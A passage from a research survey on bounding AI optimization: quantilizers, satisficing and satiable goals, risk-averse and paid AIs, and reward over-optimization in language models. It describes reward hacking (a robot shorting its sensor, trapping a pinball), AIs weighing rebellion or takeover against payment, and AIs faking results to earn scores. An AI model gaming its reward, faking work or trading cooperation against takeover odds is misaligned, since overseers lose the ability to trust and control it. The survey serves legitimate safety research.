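*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe the wrong reward in some situations. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. An ordinary reinforcement learner would stay in the shower. The paper proves that even an agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt and tries to correct for this can lose nearly all the true reward in the worst case.

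Their quantilizer visits every state of its environment, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. The guarantee assumes that good states are common. With rewards between 0 and 1, at least half of the states must have a true reward of ½ or more, at least a tenth 0.9 or more, and so on. Suppose 0.1% of states are corrupt and the threshold is 0.968. At least 3.2% of states then pass, and at most about one in 32 of those is corrupt. The agent's average true reward is therefore at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, so it loses at most about 0.06.

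Random choice helps here because the corrupt states are exactly the ones a maximizer would seek out, but not every kind of randomness works. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to the same corrupt state. A soft-max agent, which favours actions with a high estimated value but sometimes takes others, nearly always ends up in the corrupt state. A quantilizer that chooses among states rather than actions goes there only half the time. The result therefore depends on whether the designer treats actions or states as the options.

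The paper illustrates its theory with simple gridworld experiments, but the basic agent works only where it can stay in any state it chooses. A general version first estimates the value of every fixed policy, and the paper calls it unsuitable for practical use.

### When to quantilize, imitate or maximize

Carey divides an agent's true performance into an explicit reward U, which the agent is given, and an implicit reward, which covers everything the designer left out. The demonstrations count as adequate if their average implicit reward is at least −k. The strategy that does best in the worst case depends on what the implicit reward could contain.

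| Possible hidden effects | Best strategy | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | Quantilizing | Average U in the top fraction q, minus k/q |
| Harms up to size c, benefits of any size | Maximizing or imitating | Highest U minus c, or average U minus k |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitating | Average U minus k |

For the first row, suppose k = 0.1 and the demonstrations have an average U of 5, while the top 10% average 8 and the top 1% average 9. Imitation guarantees 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. A quantilizer guarantees 8 − 1 = 7 with q = 0.1, but only 9 − 10 = −1 with q = 0.01.

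The last row is the most worrying for quantilizers. If hidden benefits can be large, demonstrations can be adequate on average even if they include terrible actions. Selecting by U might keep the terrible actions and discard the ones that compensated for them.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the goal was to reach a finish line quickly, but the reward measured how far right the car was. In Hopper, a robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

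In all three environments, the reinforcement learner exploited the reward and ended with a lower true score than the quantilizers. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines. The theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in Video Pinball, so it didn't predict where they would do best. Lack of data may partly explain the Video Pinball result, as Carey had 380 recordings, of which the top 10% is only 38.

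### A maximizer with a few bits

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is merely a maximizer with a limited budget of bits. In a long, fixed list of strategies drawn at random from the trusted distribution, about one in 2^n is in the top 2^−n, so a maximizer needs only about n bits to point to one. By this measure, q = 0.01 corresponds to about 6.6 bits and q = one in a million to about 20. If so, anyone who thinks it unsafe to let a superintelligent maximizer send even a short message should also distrust a quantilizer.

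But the danger of 20 bits of selection depends on the options. If the options are short computer programs, 20 bits may be enough to start something dangerous. If they are a million plans that people might plausibly have made, the same 20 bits only determine which plan is followed. Best-of-N is itself a maximizer with log₂ N bits, and its limit on expected harm still holds. So the criticism doesn't invalidate the guarantee, though it is a good reason not to treat a very small q as mild.

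A related worry is that an agent satisfied with a "good enough" result might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would meet almost any threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very rare in its trusted distribution. If a person would do it once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most once in ten million. This reply is weaker in a software company, where people routinely write optimization programs.

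### The trusted distribution

Quantilization depends on a trusted distribution, which is hard to get. Developers would probably use a model trained to imitate people, so the quantilizer could amplify that model's mistakes as well as people's. If the model is very accurate, it may assign nearly all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A designer might be able to recover the alternatives by varying the model's starting thoughts, since people often fail to take an action only because they didn't think of it.

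Ordinary actions may also have enormous good and bad consequences that cancel out on average. The quantilizer's guarantee then starts from a large expected cost, and the agent may lose the benefits that offset that cost. MIRI lists this among the design's known weaknesses. Difficult tasks can also increase expected costs. If a person would find a working solution once in a trillion attempts, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a trillion to find it reliably, which can multiply those costs by a trillion.

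### Repeated choices

Risk accumulates when a quantilizer makes many decisions. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day, a one-in-10,000 risk per decision allows an average of one disaster a day, compared with one every hundred days under the trusted distribution in the earlier example. The total number of disasters is still only 100 times higher, because each disaster comes from a single decision.

The risk is greater when harm depends on a combination of decisions, because the factors multiply. Two independent decisions at q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely, and ten decisions at q = 0.5 can make a particular sequence 1,024 times as likely. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share every minute. Each trade is ordinary, but a long enough sequence could encode a dangerous program, which another computer might then run. A language model should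 therefore quantilize over whole answers, because quantilizing each word of a 300-word answer at q = 0.5 could produce a combined factor as high as 2^300.

The natural remedy is to choose a complete plan once, which keeps the factor at 1/q but makes the search much harder. Everitt and colleagues also warn that many high-scoring plans may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Another remedy is to assume that the total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate steps. An efficient algorithm can then compute the best policy for a fully specified decision process, but the assumption excludes cases like the trading program.

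### Building one

LessWrong's topic entry *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more a theoretical tool than a practical design. At the research organization Forethought, an author of a proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train such an AI is an open problem.

For moderate values of q, a developer could build a quantilizer without further training. The language model writes a few hundred answers, the reward model ranks them, and the developer picks one of the top few at random. But at q = one in a million, each decision would take about a million samples. Training a network to imitate the selected answers would take less compute, and developers already do this for best-of-N, but the guarantee covers only an exact quantilizer, not a network that approximates one. One suggestion is to train a second model to bet, at fixed odds, on whether an action came from the agent or from the trusted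 distribution. The agent would lose these bets if it favoured some action too strongly.

### Softer selection

No published study appears to have tested a quantilizer directly on a language model. The closest evidence comes from variants of best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues study soft best-of-N, which picks among N samples with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the proxy reward. All samples are about equally likely to be picked when λ is close to zero, and the top-scoring one is almost always picked when λ is very large.

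They prove that as N grows, the average true reward of best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best N, or the best λ for a given N. At the best λ, the proxy reward and the true reward are uncorrelated among the selected answers, so being slightly more selective doesn't increase the true reward.

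A controlled test used 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that was misleading only for the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft selection with a tuned λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. A second test used small proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained on preferences from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. Tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. Where the proxy conflicted with the larger model throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. HedgeTune requires true scores only once, for calibration, but a developer without a trustworthy judge can't use it.

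Softer selection also helped with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control a robot from images and instructions, with 75 candidate actions to choose from. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With under-responsive dynamics, always taking the top-scoring action raised this to 48.7%, and a well-chosen soft rule raised it to 53.0%. Switching from hard to soft selection also reduced safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The improvement from softening was similar with over-responsive dynamics but only 1.3 points with output noise, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit.

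### Penalizing atypical answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) still pick the top-scoring answer, but first lower the scores of unusual ones. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts less accurately on answers unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. The method needs only prompts and the model's own answers, not the true scores that HedgeTune requires.

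They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three reasoning benchmarks. The network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
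| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from a large N, and the reward model with the penalty did better than the reward model alone at its best N. On the two harder benchmarks, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer worked better still.

Some of the improvement may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours answers in the expected format, which is useful on benchmarks with a fixed format but less relevant to open-ended requests.

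Yu and colleagues also criticize an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base model's, much as a quantilizer does. That method kept accuracy from falling as N grew, but it rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They attribute this to the method treating all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. A quantilizer has the same limitation because its guarantee has to cover every possible harm, including harms that the reward model would never cause.

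## The case for agents with satiable goals, and its critics

A quantilizer limits how selectively an agent pursues its goal, but the goal may still have no upper limit. A more ambitious proposal is to build agents whose goals can be fully satisfied.

The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing in a 1956 paper on how organisms choose. Simon imagined a simple animal that needs only food, can see a few steps ahead, and wanders through a landscape with randomly placed heaps of food. It explores until it sees a heap, eats, and rests until it is hungry again. Simon showed that such an animal can have a very good chance of survival without comparing every path or ranking every meal. He was describing creatures with poor eyesight and little time to think, and did not address safety.

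Satiable goals are attractive for AI safety because an agent can stop once it has met them. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible always has a use for more steel, money and control, whereas one that wants only ten paperclips seems to have no use for these once it has the ten. Because extreme plans provoke resistance, a modest goal should also usually favour a modest plan. Critics doubt that such an agent would stop, and that it would remain satiable.

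### The objection

An agent with a satiable goal might have a utility of 1 if it has ten paperclips and 0 if it doesn't, and choose the plan with the highest expected utility. The argument against such an agent has three premises.

1. The agent can never be completely certain of success, since it may have miscounted.
2. More resources can nearly always raise the probability of success a little, for example by paying for another recount.
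3. The goal puts no price on those resources.

The agent therefore always has a reason to continue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), and adds that a wider target doesn't help. An agent that wants a million paperclips, give or take a thousand, will still see some chance that it has missed the range.

An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold has no need to raise its chance of success from 95% to 99%. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered such an agent, which values paperclips without limit but is content once the expected number reaches nine, so a 90% chance of ten is enough.

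1. A self-improving agent can rewrite itself as a maximizer.
2. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximizer's expected utility is at least as high.
3. If satisficing would reach the threshold, maximizing would reach it too.
4. The threshold rule doesn't rank acceptable plans, and becoming a maximizer may be easier than working out a complicated plan.

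Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers manage to ban every way of becoming a maximizer. But his premises show only that a satisficer would be willing to become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than his title, "Satisficers want to become maximisers." Bostrom similarly argues that the first plan an agent finds with a 95% chance of success might be the plan that maximizes that chance.

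A commenter on Armstrong's post described a case where a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximizer. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the ten, which raises her expectation to 9. Another commenter answered that Sally could instead choose her whole strategy in advance and stick to it. She would then turn down the nine without rewriting herself, and could still settle for less than the maximum in games where several strategies meet her target.

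### Which designs it defeats

Whether the objection works depends on what exactly the agent is trying to satisfy. Suppose it has four plans to choose from.

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting at most nine |
|---|---|---|
| Make ten, with a 95% chance of success | 9.5 | 8.55 |
| Add guards and recounts, for a 99.9% chance | 9.99 | 8.99 |
| Build a maximizer, with a 99.9999% chance of making 10^20 | about 10^20 | 8.99999 |
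| Enter a lottery with a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 | 10 | almost 0 |

Armstrong's satisficer accepts all four plans, even the lottery. An agent that maximizes the capped number of paperclips rejects the lottery but builds the maximizer, for a gain of less than a hundredth of a paperclip. An agent that has to keep the expected number of paperclips between 9 and 9.9 accepts only the first plan.

The objection therefore defeats a plain threshold and a plain ceiling, but it has less force against a goal that includes penalties. If guards and recounts carry a penalty worth one paperclip, the agent won't bother with them, but the designer then has to set a penalty for every side effect that matters. The objection also fails against quantilizers, provided that building a maximizer is rare in their trusted distribution.

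Other repairs can misfire. One suggestion in the discussion of Armstrong's post was to require that the agent's expected utility never later fall below the threshold. The reply was that such an agent would blind itself or switch itself off after reaching the threshold, because its expected utility can't fall if it receives no new information. Another commenter worried that an agent might build a machine to gather resources, then reach its target and stop while the machine carries on.

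### Aiming at a target

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with no utility function to maximize. The user sets an aspiration, such as getting 14 apples in expectation. The agent tries to hit that number, so maximizing apples would make it fail.

The agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. It can reach any target in between by tossing a weighted coin and then either minimizing or maximizing the total. This proves that the target is feasible, but it would be a terrible way to act. The project gives the example of an agent tasked with restoring the pre-industrial climate, measured by average temperature. It could get the right expected temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

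At each step, the actual algorithm picks one action that would leave the agent at or below its target and another that would leave it at or above, and randomizes between them so that the average meets the target. It then adjusts the target to fit the totals still possible. Suppose the agent can buy one apple or none on each of two days, and the target is one. Buying none on the first day leaves a possible total of 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5, and buying one leaves 1 to 2, with a midpoint of 1.5. The target is halfway between these midpoints, so the agent tosses a fair coin, and it does so again on the second day. It ends up with one apple half the time, none a quarter of the time, and two a quarter of the time, for an average of exactly one.

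Many policies have the same average, and the project aims to use this freedom to select safe ones, but this has proved difficult. In one example, the agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest at most six a day. A simple rule meant to discourage extreme actions made it harvest six on each of the first two days. A similar rule made it do nothing for four days and then harvest six on each of the last two.

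An agent with a goal of 14 apples on average could also gamble, since a one-in-a-billion chance of 14 billion apples has an expected value of 14. The project has not yet addressed agents that get others to maximize for them. Its design needs a hard-coded decision rule, separate from the learned model of the world, so a language model alone can't be the agent.

### Several goals with diminishing returns

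Living things have many needs, and too much of something can be as bad as too little. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, suggest training language models on rewards with this structure, where some goals have a set point, like body temperature, and others have diminishing returns, like wealth.

Diminishing returns give an agent more reason to divide its effort among its goals. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two goals. If its score is the total number of hours spent, every split is equally good, but giving one goal even slightly more weight makes it best to spend all ten hours on that goal. If each goal is instead worth the square root of the hours spent on it, spending all ten on one goal scores about 3.2, while an even split scores about 4.5.

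This doesn't answer Armstrong, who pointed out that several thresholds can be combined into one. The agent can measure how far each goal is above its minimum, take the smallest surplus, and require its expected value to be positive. That is a single satisficing goal, so the original argument applies. A commenter replied that a maximizer of the smallest surplus would at least have to serve every goal on the list. The longer the list, the harder it is to serve all of it while ruining something that people value but forgot to include. So even if the agent does become a maximizer, there is reason to expect less damage from it.

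### Risk-averse agents

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) accepts that an AI might turn out to have the wrong goals and asks what would make it cooperate anyway. The proposal is to train AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The ideal is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets its aversion to risk. Utility can never exceed 1, however much the AI owns.

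Suppose an AI thinks that a rebellion would succeed with probability p, giving it enormous wealth, and would otherwise leave it with nothing. Humans offer to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, and it believes with probability q that they will keep their word. Cooperation is better if q × u(x) is greater than p, which means

x > −(1/α) log(1 − p/q).

The table gives the smallest sufficient offer for p = 50%, with α = 0.01 for the risk-averse AI.

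| Chance that humans pay (q) | Risk-neutral AI | Risk-averse AI |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 60% | 83% of the universe | $180 |
| 90% | 56% of the universe | $82 |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying far more than the minimum, partly in case developers misjudge the AI's attitude to risk and partly because AIs may have moral status.

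The proposal relies on Bostrom's premise that an agent with a bounded goal cares mostly about the probability of getting enough. A salary may be more certain than a takeover. But if a takeover is more likely to succeed than the AI is to be paid, no offer is large enough. Forethought concedes that this is true of extremely powerful AIs, and hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker ones for help aligning their successors. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that AIs would then rebel only when nobody could stop them, which would deprive people of warning shots. The reply was that an AI could provide similar evidence by revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment.

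More risk aversion is not always safer. With α = 1, an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394, because $10 gives it nearly all the utility it can have. Rich risk-averse agents may also spend heavily on security. With α = 0.01, an AI with $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing everything would give up half its money to cut that chance to 0.1%, while a risk-neutral AI would not.

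Forethought argues that such AIs need not become lazy as they get richer, because a utility function of this kind describes only preferences between gambles and implies nothing about effort. People work less for an extra dollar when they are rich because they dislike effort, and developers may be able to avoid training that aversion into an AI.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

Forethought's plan requires developers to train a particular attitude to risk. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, instead starts with whatever unintended preferences training has produced. Some of these may take almost no resources to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score from a grader without caring whether the score affects the model that people use. Developers could give it the score as long as they didn't catch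 it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

A satiable goal can be compared to hunger, which isn't a moral motive but is compatible with being a good person as long as there is food. Many people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

To decide how much to give the AI, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed benefit and, say, a 99% chance of the outcome it wants most among those that take few resources to provide. They would adjust the guaranteed benefit until the AI had no clear preference between the two. If all its unintended preferences took few resources to satisfy and it was 90% confident that the developers would keep providing the benefit, a takeover would appeal to it only if it expected to succeed more than about 89% of the time.

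Redwood Research expects the greatest benefit in work that people can't easily check, such as safety research. An AI that already has its score has less reason to fake good results, so any real wish to help has more influence. But the AI may try less hard if the desire for a high score was what kept it working after its code failed ten tests. Some extra training might restore the effort, but it might also make the AI harder to satisfy.

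Ambitious goals are a more serious limit because small payments don't satisfy them. In the proposal's simplified example, 90% of an AI's motives are cheap to satisfy and 10% are ambitious and misaligned. Once developers have satisfied the cheap ones, only the ambitious ones remain unsatisfied, although the AI could still lose its payments. Redwood Research also doesn't expect the method to restrain AIs that are vastly more powerful than people.

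Developers also have to find out what the AI wants. In a small trial, the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 either a $50 donation to charity or a 90% chance of something cheap of its choice. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one of two conversations and declined both in the other. It generally denied having such preferences, but two conversations are too few to establish whether that was true.

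### What happened when language models had to keep a balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models can pursue limited goals over many steps. They used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a set point by choosing how much to consume, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. A second version had two independent quantities. In a third task, the model had to divide ten units per step between two growing totals with diminishing returns, and in a fourth, it had to harvest a crop without exhausting it. Each run lasted 100 steps, with ten runs per task. The model could see its earlier moves and the reward for each.

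Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report no failure rates in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because runs go wrong at different steps and favour different goals. The closest substitute is a set of verdicts in the project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*.

| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
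| One quantity near a set point | Mostly succeeded | Mostly succeeded |
| Two quantities near set points | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Two totals with diminishing returns | Failed | Failed, but mostly succeeded with a hint |
| Sustainable harvest | Partly failed | Partly failed |

The failures often began after a period of good play. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within about ten points of their set points for 41 steps, then began adding too much to one of them, which finished more than 200 points too high. In the most extreme example, the excess reached 10,978 while the other quantity was three points off. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run of the balancing task by dividing its units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it put all ten into the same total at every step and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The hint, a sentence saying that balance is rewarded, helped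 but did not prevent every failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the runs resemble the behaviour of runaway optimizers, and suspect that training on a simple sum of rewards may be partly responsible. But the runs also look like pattern completion. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini's consumption went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, and near the end 310, 315, 320, 325. A model that continues its own number series would produce this whatever its goals. A later version of *BioBlue* favours this kind of explanation but leaves open why the problem appears only with several goals. Pattern completion alone should have caused the same problem in the runs with one quantity.

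A test based on prompts can show that a model fails to follow a limited goal described in text, even when the displayed rewards penalize excess, but it can't show which part of training caused the failure. Both models were already trained, and the rewards in these runs were words in a prompt that changed nothing in the models. Testing the suspicion about summed rewards would require training one copy of a model on summed rewards and another on diminishing rewards, then giving both the same tasks.

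### From a saturating signal to a saturating goal

Even a positive result from that experiment would apply only to the situations tested. An agent can have an unlimited goal even when its reward is capped, as in the flight-booking example. Conversely, natural selection sets no limit on how many surviving offspring count as success, yet it produced hunger, which a meal can satisfy.

Forethought therefore advises against paying AIs in points, a score that developers control. An AI might be easy to satisfy with points and still want unlimited paperclips. Money can buy paperclips, so an AI that is risk-averse about money is less likely to want unlimited amounts of something money can buy. The proposal also relies on rewarding choices between gambles, which is a more direct way to test whether an AI has had enough than capping its reward.

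Those choices still have to be small enough to offer in training. Consider an AI with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) + w / 10^9.

On gambles of up to $1,000, the last term adds at most a millionth, and no realistic test would distinguish this AI from the one that cooperates for $394. With resources worth 10^15 dollars, the same term adds a million, and the AI would value a 50% chance of taking over far more than any modest salary. In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender of the proposal was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training, but thought the chance was good enough to be worth pursuing.

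## Does saturation prevent proxy gaming?

Satiable goals are still mostly a proposal, but researchers have tested finite margins and capped rewards on language models. Most of these tests check for over-optimization. One cause of over-optimization is proxy gaming, or scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

### Where true quality peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model in place of human raters, as Dai and colleagues later did. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy with PPO or best-of-N selection, without capping the proxy reward, and tracked the gold reward.

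The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With PPO it followed

R(d) = d (a − b log d),

where R is the gain in gold reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. (With best-of-N it followed d(a − bd).) The slope of the PPO curve is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(a/b − 1),

and the gain there is b × d. For illustration, let a = 1 and b = 0.4.

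| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

A lower b moves the peak to a higher KL divergence. With b = 0.3, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 106, with a gain of 3.1. In the PPO experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while a hardly changed. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The best stopping point therefore depends on the reward model, and developers can't assume it will be the same for the next one.

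The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of gold reward, however high the score. Noise of this kind makes optimization less efficient but never harmful, so a cap would only throw away real improvement. The gold reward falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as scores rise. For example, a reward model might learn from short answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Capping the reward makes sense for errors like these.

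### Three losses at seven strengths

Rafailov and colleagues made the most direct comparison of saturating and non-saturating losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Models over-optimized with all three losses: DPO, IPO and the hinge loss. As the penalty weight β fell and the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then dropped. With the weakest penalties, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The hinge loss did about as badly as DPO, although it saturates at a finite margin. IPO did better, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately with every loss.

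Developers would have had trouble spotting the decline from their training statistics, because among models of the same size, neither the final loss nor the accuracy in ranking preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

Rafailov and colleagues blame answers that are missing from the data. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equally often, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A model could therefore minimize the loss by giving A and B half the time each, or by giving C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. Both models have the same loss because C never appears in a comparison.

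IPO's finite target sets how much more likely A should be than B, but it doesn't stop probability from moving to other responses. With a single vote for A and β = 1, the target makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 73% and 27% meet that target, and so do 0.73% and 0.27%, with the other 99% on a third response, C. In a small test with one preference pair and a simple recurrent network, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. This shift explains why all three over-optimize, but not why IPO did better on summaries.

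Pulling back may matter more than stopping, since updates on other pairs can carry a finished pair past its target and only IPO brings it back. Two other differences could also explain the result. IPO's push weakens as a pair approaches the target, whereas the hinge's stays constant. If 73% of the labels on similar pairs favour one kind of answer, the squared loss settles at x = 0.46 and the hinge at x = 1, so the margin under IPO is less than half as large even if no pair overshoots. IPO models also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. If they seldom reached the distance at which DPO declined, the lack of a decline is weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

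Repeating this experiment with the truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − x)², could separate these explanations, because it has the same slope as the squared loss below the target and no slope above it. If it did as well as IPO at the same KL divergence, pulling back would be unnecessary. If it declined like SLiC, pulling back would be the likely cause of IPO's advantage.

Later evidence covers only parts of this comparison. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with Gemma2-2B and with Anthropic's dialogue data. Several benchmark papers from 2025 and 2026 included IPO and SLiC as baselines, but they reported single win rates, which don't show how quality changes with KL divergence. IPO usually scored below DPO in these papers. This is compatible with the trends Rafailov and colleagues saw, because a loss can delay the decline in quality without raising peak quality.

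### Reward errors with heavy tails

A different argument for capping the reward concerns rare, enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its true utility stays about the same.

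Suppose the error in the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A model can pick a large t and raise the probability of answers with errors above t to 10/t, leaving everything else almost unchanged. These answers have an average error of 1.5t, so the average proxy reward rises by about 15 whatever t is.

| t | Share of answers above t, before | After | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
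| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the model exploits the error once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves normally. The developer sees a large improvement in reward with a negligible KL penalty, but users see no improvement. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average reward by at most 0.024.

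A bounded reward closes this loophole. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average can rise by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.0003 allows a gain of at most about 0.012.

However, the bound has to apply to the reward for each answer. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that levels off as the average reward rises. Once the average is high enough, reducing the KL divergence improves the objective more than raising the reward further. Relying on a few extreme reward errors then keeps the average high with the least KL divergence. The constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues, which minimizes the KL divergence while holding each average reward at a target, would have the same weakness if its rewards had heavy-tailed errors.

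Making a quantilizer more selective doesn't help either if the error is independent of true utility and has a much heavier tail. As q approaches zero, nearly all the chosen answers score highly because of the error, so their average true utility returns to that of the reference model.

A cap can also create a new error. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and so is their real value to the trader. If the developer caps the reward at a profit or loss of $1,000, the agent has no reason to prefer losing $1,000 to losing $1 million.

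Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random or model-written sequences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

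If errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty should keep improving the model, but Gao and colleagues found that the model got worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that the features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Capping the reward limits how much reward these features can earn, but it doesn't remove their link to worse answers.

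### How much reward there is to gain

Two papers from 2026 ask how much any method could gain for a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective and derive

gain in average reward = β × [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

The second term measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. In the earlier example with three equally likely answers that score 0, 3 and 5, and β = 1, the two terms are 0.70 and 1.37. Their sum, 2.07, equals the increase in average reward.

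This formula measures the gain in the reward that training optimizes. When that reward is a proxy, the optimal policy also multiplies an answer's odds by e^(N/β), where N is how much the proxy overrates the answer. Relative to an answer scored correctly, one overrated by 2 points becomes about 7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 485 million times as likely at β = 0.1.

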